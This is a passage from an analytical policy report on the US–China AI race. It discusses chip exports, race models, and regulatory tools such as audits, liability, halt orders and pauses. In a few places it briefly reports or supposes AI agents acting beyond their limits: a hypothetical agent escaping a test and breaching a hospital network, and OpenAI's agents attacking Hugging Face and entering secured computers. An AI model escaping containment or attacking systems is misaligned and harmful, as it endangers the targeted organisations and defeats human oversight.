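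However, chip sales can serve a strategy of dominance. When the government allowed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. A country whose developers depend on foreign chips is easier to pressure later, and its own chipmakers lose customers. Trump also kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of the December deal, so American companies would still have had better chips.

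The strength of the test depends on how likely a racing state would be to approve the sales. Suppose the observer in the example is 66% confident that the state is racing, and a state that is not racing would have a 50% chance of approving the sales. If a racing state would have only a 20% chance, the approvals should lower the observer's confidence to about 44%. If Lutnick's reasoning makes the sales more attractive to a racing state and raises that chance to 40%, the observer's confidence falls only to about 61%. The approvals count against the dominance reading, but less than they first seem to.

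Motives also differ within the American government, which an observer misses by asking what "America" wants. The president approved chip sales to China, while members of both parties in Congress were pressing for tighter limits. One bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

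The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models look more like a race for dominance than light regulation does, because they shut out allies as well as rivals. But they lasted only 18 days, and officials justified them by citing a security fault in the model.

### The agreement with China on an AI dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides were due to talk next by November. A government that cared only about winning would gain little from telling its rival about accidents.

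But rivals often talk while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for decades. Both wanted to avoid an accidental war, and a racing state wants that as much as any other. The dialogue is therefore weaker evidence about motive than the chip approvals. It could become stronger evidence if the two governments used it to agree to limits on their own developers, which a racing state would be reluctant to accept.

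The dialogue could still make the security dilemma less dangerous, whatever the motives. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Beijing might take the accident for an attack unless American officials had a channel through which they could explain what had happened and help stop the agent. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them.

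### How others have read American restraint

In public, Chinese officials have emphasised the risk of being shut out of AI, although commentators often assume that Beijing sees light American regulation as a bid for supremacy. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He criticised monopoly and restrictions on technology and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. A country could shut others out even if it regulated its own companies strictly.

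At an event around the Paris summit, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, regretted that worsening relations between China and the United States were hurting cooperation on AI risks. She did not single out the lack of American rules.

The clearest sign that American words affected Chinese policy is an August 2025 Financial Times report that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's comment about addiction insulting, and that officials then looked for ways to discourage companies from buying the chip. The report relied on unnamed sources, and China had other reasons to prefer domestic chips. Still, the reported events match what the security dilemma predicts, with one side treating an offer as a threat and trying to depend less on the other.

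Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new American name for AI, according to Reuters, but its own statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

European leaders have mostly treated the American approach as a competition that Europe should join. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the Paris summit that the AI race was far from over and promised to cut red tape. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for simpler rules so that Europe could get back in step with the rest of the world. They accepted the language of a race but were talking mainly about investment and industry. Later European worries about being cut off from American models were not about how light American rules were.

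Some foreign press commentary goes further than these officials did. Asia Times described the July plan as envisioning "a world controlled by all-knowing US technology". This is one publication's reading and should not be taken as the view of any Asian government. Governments may also say less in public than they believe, so the absence of a complaint does not prove that Beijing is unconcerned about American policy.

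In the United States, many critics suspect industry influence more than a desire for global dominance. Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*, reported complaints that the plan favoured big technology companies. Among supporters, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's Paris speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technology without first asking the state. R Street itself favours that principle, so it had reason to find it in the speech, and critics of large companies likewise had reason to find corporate influence in the plan.

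### How Americans read China's rules

China regulates AI much more directly than the United States does. Since 2023, national rules have required companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values". Many services must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

American officials often see such rules as instruments of political control. The July 2025 plan tells CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Its section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies treats rule-making as part of the contest.

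Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment objects to this way of reading China. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he writes that people in the West often dismiss Chinese rules as irrelevant or see them only as part of a geopolitical contest. He argues that the rules deserve study because they affect how Chinese companies build AI and could offer lessons to other governments. However, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, finds that Chinese regulation looks strict but that the authorities have often been lenient to help the industry grow.

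These readings expose a problem for anyone who infers motives from regulation. If restraint makes a race more likely, regulation has to make it less likely. In the illustrative example, restraint raises the observer's belief from 30% to 39%. Had the state imposed binding rules instead, the belief should have fallen to

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.03 / 0.31, or about 10%.

If an observer would conclude that a state is racing for dominance whether its AI rules were light or strict, that conclusion comes from the observer's existing suspicion rather than the rules.

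Readers can have good reasons to interpret similar rules differently in different countries. A content rule in a one-party state may serve censorship, while an American rule against dangerous biological advice serves another purpose. But readers then need to know each rule's purpose and how officials enforce it. Counting rules alone would make China appear to be racing less than the United States, which is not how most American officials see it.

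### Whether race language does harm

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge set out the best-known objection to race language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They describe three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists, because it encourages fear and makes people less willing to discuss what they want from the technology. If a race does begin, developers may neglect safety to move faster, and governments may come into conflict. If somebody wins, a small group could gain enormous power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted governments and researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

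The security dilemma explains how talk of an AI race can lead to a real one. A leader may talk about winning mainly to persuade voters or legislators at home, but foreign officials hear it too. If they respond by speeding up their own AI development, the leader can then point to a real race that such talk helped to start.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre argued more narrowly that military spending on AI was too low to count as an arms race in the usual sense. He still worried about a security dilemma in which armed forces, afraid that an enemy would be first, put systems into use without testing them properly.

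Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then the story had narrowed to a supposed race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, which would give the winner a decisive advantage. He argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing such a race, though Chinese and American companies clearly compete. Acting on the story could still make it true.

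Decisions in Washington give the objection some practical support. Trump publicly gave America's lead over China as his reason for rejecting the May 2026 draft of the early-access order, and the version he later signed gave the government much less time to examine a model. Industry officials had also wanted a shorter review, so fear of China may not have been the deciding factor.

Defenders of the language reply that the rivalry is real and that avoiding the word "race" would not slow Chinese developers down. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally did not think the administration was exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. One observer it quoted, from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called it "an AI arms race". Investment firms benefit from excitement about technology shares, but other evidence also supports the claim. In 2017 the Chinese government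 set a target of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind the best American ones on cyber tasks.

This reply shows that there is a contest, but not that it has a point at which one side wins. The space race, which the White House used as its comparison, had such a point because only one country could be first to land people on the Moon. Most competition in AI does not. Companies overtake one another every few months, and an American hospital loses nothing when a Chinese hospital gets better at reading scans.

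If a future AI system gave its owner a lasting military advantage, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Anyone who expects such a system soon has a coherent reason to talk about a race, while people who doubt it can treat the same rivalry as ordinary competition with some serious military risks. Even those who expect it need a reason to think the winner could control the system, because otherwise the winner would be the first to have an accident.

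## Whether lighter rules keep a country ahead

American officials who defend light regulation by pointing to China rely on three claims: that rules slow AI developers down, that slower developers would lose the country's lead, and that losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent. The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, a rule that delays developers by three days can't lose a six-month lead, however bad losing it would be.

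In a commentary in SC Media, James Turgal of the security company Optiv describes the case for lighter rules. Supporters warn that compliance costs would burden start-ups, that skilled people and money would move to countries with fewer rules, and that rivals face no equivalent restrictions. Turgal takes these concerns seriously but considers them incomplete, because he thinks AI becomes a liability for a country that builds it faster than it can defend itself.

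### How much rules slow developers

How much a rule holds developers back depends on whether it makes them spend money or wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, estimates the cost of laws that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Testing might cost a company $25 million, at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion that the essay expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. People who work at AI companies suggested about 1%, counting extra staff, complexity and delay. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

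According to the essay, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years. If training costs rise by 2%, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of computing power improves ability by the same amount, the lead shrinks by log(1.02)/log(10), or about 0.9%, which is three to six days.

These figures are a commentator's estimates, and they fit rules that cost money better than rules that impose a wait. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, which is several times longer. But a release can be delayed without delaying research. The order took finished models away from customers and stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using them, but it didn't forbid the company to train the next one. Similarly, in 2023 Google opened its Bard chatbot to people in the European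 Union about two months later than to most of the world, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator, but it could keep improving the model in the meantime.

Rules for everyone who uses AI could do more damage than rules for a few giant developers. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2024 Colorado law under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions would have to assess it every year for discrimination. A small clinic might decide not to use AI at all. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the EU's 2018 privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. That law covers small app makers as well as large companies, so the result is better evidence about laws like Colorado's than about the cost of testing frontier models. Discouraging the use of AI would matter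 more if, as Astral Codex Ten thinks, China hopes to win by putting AI to use rather than by building the best model.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average, measured from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) starts from that figure but would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

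The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research organisation, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, according to ChinaTalk. That should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of this through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The remaining gap of 6.5 months is close to Epoch's figure, which gives the estimate some support, but there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, so it could be well off.

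Other estimates cover different things. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months concerns open-weight models and cyber tasks. CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to match the cyber abilities of the newest American models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Most of these figures support a lead of several months to a year.

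Many people in Washington believe that China is closer to the United States in AI than the benchmarks suggest. Qian examined their reasons in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Nobody Qian asked could say how large a lead would be enough. If every lead is considered too small, no measurement of the gap could justify a rule.

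### What happens to China when America slows down

If Chinese developers learn from American models, slowing American development would give them less to learn from. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. Besides distillation, they can buy last year's training data cheaply, copy methods that American companies have already proved, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without all this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

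Release delays would probably preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTalk. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months while they tested it, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer for new answers to copy. American research would continue in the meantime, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow.

Limits on research itself would reduce the lead more. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth a little over three. Halving American computing power would then erase about half of the present lead. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

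This reassurance depends on how much China still copies. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, China should fall further behind, but delaying a model's release would then do little more to slow China down. A delay also doesn't stop spies from stealing the model before it is released.

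CSIS judges that the administration has not substantiated its case against regulation. The best evidence against that judgement comes from Amodei, who favours regulation. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling "very substantial". Six weeks is 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a 12-month lead. Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. If developers produced two generations a year and each wait delayed the next model in full, they would lose four to six months a year, and a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone in one to three years.

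That is close to the worst case, since people and older models would keep working during the wait and Chinese developers would have less to copy. It still shows that some rules could end a country's lead, though not that a duty to test and report would. CSIS's judgement is therefore sound for the cheaper safety laws, but it would be rash to apply it to every rule that makes developers wait.

Access to chips probably affects the gap more than safety testing does. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called it the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from weaker competitors, but IFP also estimates that the lead comes mainly from computing power. If a government's concern is keeping the lead, it seems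 inconsistent to refuse a $25 million test for fear of China while approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

### What a lead is good for

A country that is ahead can use its lead to take more precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

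A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth almost s − Δ. It leaves the leader alone if

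s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower's expected utility would be 0.3 if it let the leader win, but almost 0.4 if it reduced its own safety enough to win. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

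| Lead | Safety at enmity 0.25 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Starting from a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, either doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8. The result supports both people who want the United States further ahead and people who want better relations with China. If a single policy, such as chip controls, raised both the lead and the enmity by 50%, safety would not change.

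The lead helps only because the leader uses it to slow down and take precautions. A team that took no precautions and kept its whole lead would win and then cause a disaster. The model therefore doesn't support the policy of a government that wants a lead but never intends to slow down.

The model does explain why one country might hesitate to regulate alone. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, suppose a law makes the leader keep its safety at 0.6. The follower then wins with safety just under 0.4, and the risk of disaster stays at about 60%. A law requiring complete safety from the leader would reduce the risk to about 20%, because the follower could take more care and still win. If both teams had to keep safety at 0.6, the leader would win and the risk would fall to 40%.

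Armstrong and colleagues also found that more rivals usually make the race more dangerous. When enmity is 1, each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the teams know one another's abilities, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowledge adds to the danger, since the risk is only 50% if neither of two teams knows any team's ability, including its own. Published estimates of the US–China gap could therefore do some harm, although without them officials could only guess how long they could delay without losing the lead.

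The model assumes a race with one finish and one winner, while real developers release new AI systems every few months. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though customers may prefer a system that behaves reliably. The follower can't learn from the leader's work, though ChinaTalk considers such learning central. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they also left out differences in enmity between teams and uncertainty about abilities. Nobody knows whether a lead of seven months corresponds to 0.2 or 0.02, so the percentages are not forecasts about the United States and China.

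### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Supporters of lighter rules also have to compare the harm of a catastrophic accident with the harm of losing the lead. Suppose a rule reduces the chance of an accident from 5% to 4% but raises the chance of losing the lead from 20% to 22%. Because the rule adds two percentage points of one risk to remove one point of the other, going without it is better only if losing the lead would be more than half as bad as the accident.

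Anthropic's *2028* argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to help governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power among nations. If so, it matters a great deal who has the strongest systems. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter, and why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh them.

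The answer may depend on the danger. Hospitals could limit the damage from a rival's better cyber model by patching their software faster, but a country would find it much harder to undo a rival's lasting military advantage.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI systems that automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees want the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated research, but the letter doesn't ask for a pause.

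The employees assume that no single company or country can slow down alone, as the race model also implies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would benefit from a joint slowdown but would lose by slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the employees propose verification so that every company faces the same rules at the same time. Applied to China, this assumes that Beijing might accept limits if it could check that Americans were keeping to them. In their letter, the employees ask for the means of verification, which doesn't require China to have agreed already.

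In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down: AI is increasingly used to build AI, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger.

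He assumes China will keep going unless it agrees to stop. Qian quotes him as writing that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries. But the year or two he wants is longer than the 6 to 12 month lead he thinks the United States usually has. Democracies could get that much time on their own only if the lead grew or if China slowed down as it lost models to copy. This is why his plan includes action against distillation and a ban on selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

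These measures may make the later agreement harder to get. *Targeting China's AI*, an editorial in the state-backed Global Times, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that would hold China back first and negotiate afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, another state newspaper, also saw an attempt to slow Chinese progress but supported cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. Neither editorial commits the Chinese government to anything, but they suggest that enmity, the other half of the race model's formula, could rise along with the lead.

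Some American critics distrust Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit on progress could help the leading company stay ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limit, but it has no bearing on whether a limit is needed. Amodei asked Congress for binding rules in a second essay on 30 November. He still rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

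### Trump's refusal

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down. He said "We're leading China in AI" and "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Trump's position assumes that China will not slow down, that the race has a winner and that delay could change who wins. Amodei accepts much of this, but he would give up part of a lead for safety, while Trump wants to keep all of it. China may not be Trump's only concern. An Associated Press report carried in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says he also sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market.

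The assumption that China won't slow down is the easiest of the three to test, because the two governments have already agreed to talk about AI. Before their September meeting, the Center for American Progress urged them to start discussing how both could moderate the speed of AI development. IFP recommends that they use the dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them, which wouldn't require either country to give up any of its lead.

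## How much regulation to impose while AI changes fast

Even a country that could regulate AI without losing its lead would have to decide how much to regulate, and how soon. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge explained why the timing is hard. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. By the time governments wanted to remove it, oil companies and carmakers had built their products around it.

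Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. With AI, a government has to ask how easily it could correct both the harm it fears and the rule it is considering.

### Whether anyone can reverse the harm

The best argument for waiting is that people are learning about AI quickly, while a bad law can remain in force after the problem it was meant to address is gone. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This also lends some support to early rules, since legislators were able to change the law. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that they had removed important safety and testing requirements.

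The best argument for acting now is that some harms are permanent. If a spy steals a model's weights (its parameters), the developer can't get them back. Laws also take time to work. The leading bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give large developers a year to publish their safety plans. Outside experts might not start judging those plans until a year after the government licenses the first such experts. If Congress waited for a disaster before passing such a law, most of the protection would arrive at least a year after the disaster.

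A hypothetical example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and completely prevents one kind of attack. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and after a year everyone will know. If it is real, a year without the rule leads to $15 billion of damage. The expected damage from waiting is $1.5 billion, which is less than the rule costs, so the government should wait.

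Now suppose the attackers steal something nobody can recover, and use it to do the same damage every year for ten years. The expected cost of waiting rises to $15 billion. The cost of acting depends on how long an unnecessary rule would survive. If it lasts n years, acting costs

2 + 0.9 × 2 × (n − 1) billion dollars,

because there is a 90% chance that every year after the first is wasted. (If the danger is real, the government needs the rule from the second year onwards anyway, so those years don't affect the choice.)

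| How long an unnecessary rule lasts | Cost of acting now | If the harm ends after a year | If the harm lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2 billion | Wait | Act |
| 3 years | $5.6 billion | Wait | Act |
| 10 years | $18.2 billion | Wait | Wait |

Early regulation therefore makes most sense when the harm would be permanent and the rule is easy to remove. Stolen model weights and engineered pathogens would do permanent harm, while the harm from much fraud ends because a bank can refund its customers and change its security checks. The calculation also assumes that waiting a year will settle the question, but if the evidence stays mixed, a government that always waits for more will never act.

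### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. It consists mainly of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but does not rule out later regulation, according to an Associated Press report in CityNews.

Nobody can enforce the accord. If an auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a release, the company can release the model anyway, and a competitor that keeps its promise may lose customers. The accord covers how companies check their own models, so it does not directly strengthen the defences of a hospital or waterworks.

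Public scrutiny can put some pressure on companies to keep voluntary promises, but only if the public knows what they promised. The government's reviews of new models under Executive Order 14409 follow an unpublished framework. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates, urged Trump to publish it.

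### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must normally tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

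A developer can satisfy much of a disclosure law by publishing a weak plan and following it. The law helps journalists, customers and legislators notice the weakness, but somebody then has to make the company do better.

Incident reports could help defenders if the warnings reached them. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new official at the Commerce Department, who would keep the reports confidential and give Congress an anonymised summary once a year from 2028. The bill doesn't require the official to warn CISA or the organisations at risk. Adding that duty would create little extra burden, and it would give organisations such as water companies some practical benefit from a rule that otherwise only constrains developers.

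### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than disclosure by requiring outside audits. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would create an annual outside audit to check whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. For the biggest companies, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the plan was good enough.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
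|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan, register and have an annual audit |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also have a licensed verifier assess its safety at least every six months |

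A developer counts as large only if it meets both financial tests, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would be exempt from the safety plan and the audit.

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which might be lenient to avoid losing a rich client. To limit this problem, the bill would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, and would require the verifier to send its report to the government and the company at the same time. But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of being sued would do little to deter carelessness.

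The standard itself is vague. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent people could easily disagree. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggested using established international standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

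Audits mainly constrain developers, but they can also help defence indirectly. For example, if a verifier finds that a company protects its model weights badly, the company can fix the problem and keep attackers from getting the model.

### Liability with a safe harbour

Courts can also make companies pay for harm. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, proposes a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. According to Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, he thinks that making software companies pay for every harmful error would "kill off software development", but that a company should be liable if it skipped basic precautions, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source component.

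Knake's proposal concerns software makers in general. Suppose criminals break into a clinic through its booking system. The clinic could sue if the maker had used a component with a flaw that somebody had fixed two years earlier, but not if nobody had known about the flaw and the maker had taken the other precautions. The rule directly strengthens defence by giving companies a reason to make safer products, and it works whichever AI model the attacker used. Knake now works for a firm that invests in cybersecurity companies, so he may gain from stricter standards, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

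A safe harbour fails when its list of precautions goes out of date. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, warned that AI changes the kinds of attack a company faces, and that any mandate would have to define clearly what counts as compliance. Companies would also need an inventory of the software they run, which Josephine Wolff of Tufts University called important and very hard to make.

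Ordinary liability law has another gap. An employer usually has to pay when an employee harms someone while doing the company's work, but the Cato Institute says this rule doesn't apply when an AI agent causes such harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Two proposals in the Senate and House would let victims sue the developers or operators of such agents. The proposals would mainly constrain AI companies, but they would also give those companies a reason to contain their agents.

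### European powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator, the European Commission, continuing authority over general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

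Europe's maximum fine for a company with $40 billion in sales would be $1.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's usual maximum of $1 million a day for each violation would be less than 1% of that company's daily sales, so a wealthy developer might pay it rather than comply.

European law has less power over a model that a company uses only internally in California. A developer can also delay selling a model in Europe, which may leave European defenders without it. The EU AI Act therefore mostly constrains developers, although its security duties can keep attackers from obtaining powerful models.

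### Authority to halt a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". After a preliminary decision, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Companies that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

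A developer could ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where officials would have to justify the order. But no court could review a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one, unless the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. An order as short as the 18-day export controls on Anthropic could end without a judge considering it. Anthropic's draft bill would instead make officials go to a judge first.

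The bill would stop federal officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as espionage, might still be able to use export law.

Halting a model can be a useful defence if the model is attacking someone from its developer's computers. It is of little use once strangers have copied the weights, and it can take a tool away from defenders, as the June controls did. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A secretary's order to halt a system would then be more likely to work, because the developer would be able to switch it off.

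### A pause or a ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development and has modelled its campaign on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons.

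A ban has to define which systems it covers, and some of the bill's criteria already describe existing ones. These include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured computers without permission, which OpenAI's agents did in July. If the ban covered only models that met every criterion, developers could keep working on very dangerous systems that missed one. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models that defenders already use to find flaws.

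A pause also has to bind foreign rivals, or the country that imposes it may lose its lead. The pause would improve defence only if organisations used the extra time. A small water company that couldn't afford a second technician before the pause still couldn't afford one during it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter. The argument over preemption in the FRONTIER Act is confusing because people often mix up the bill with an earlier draft by the same sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

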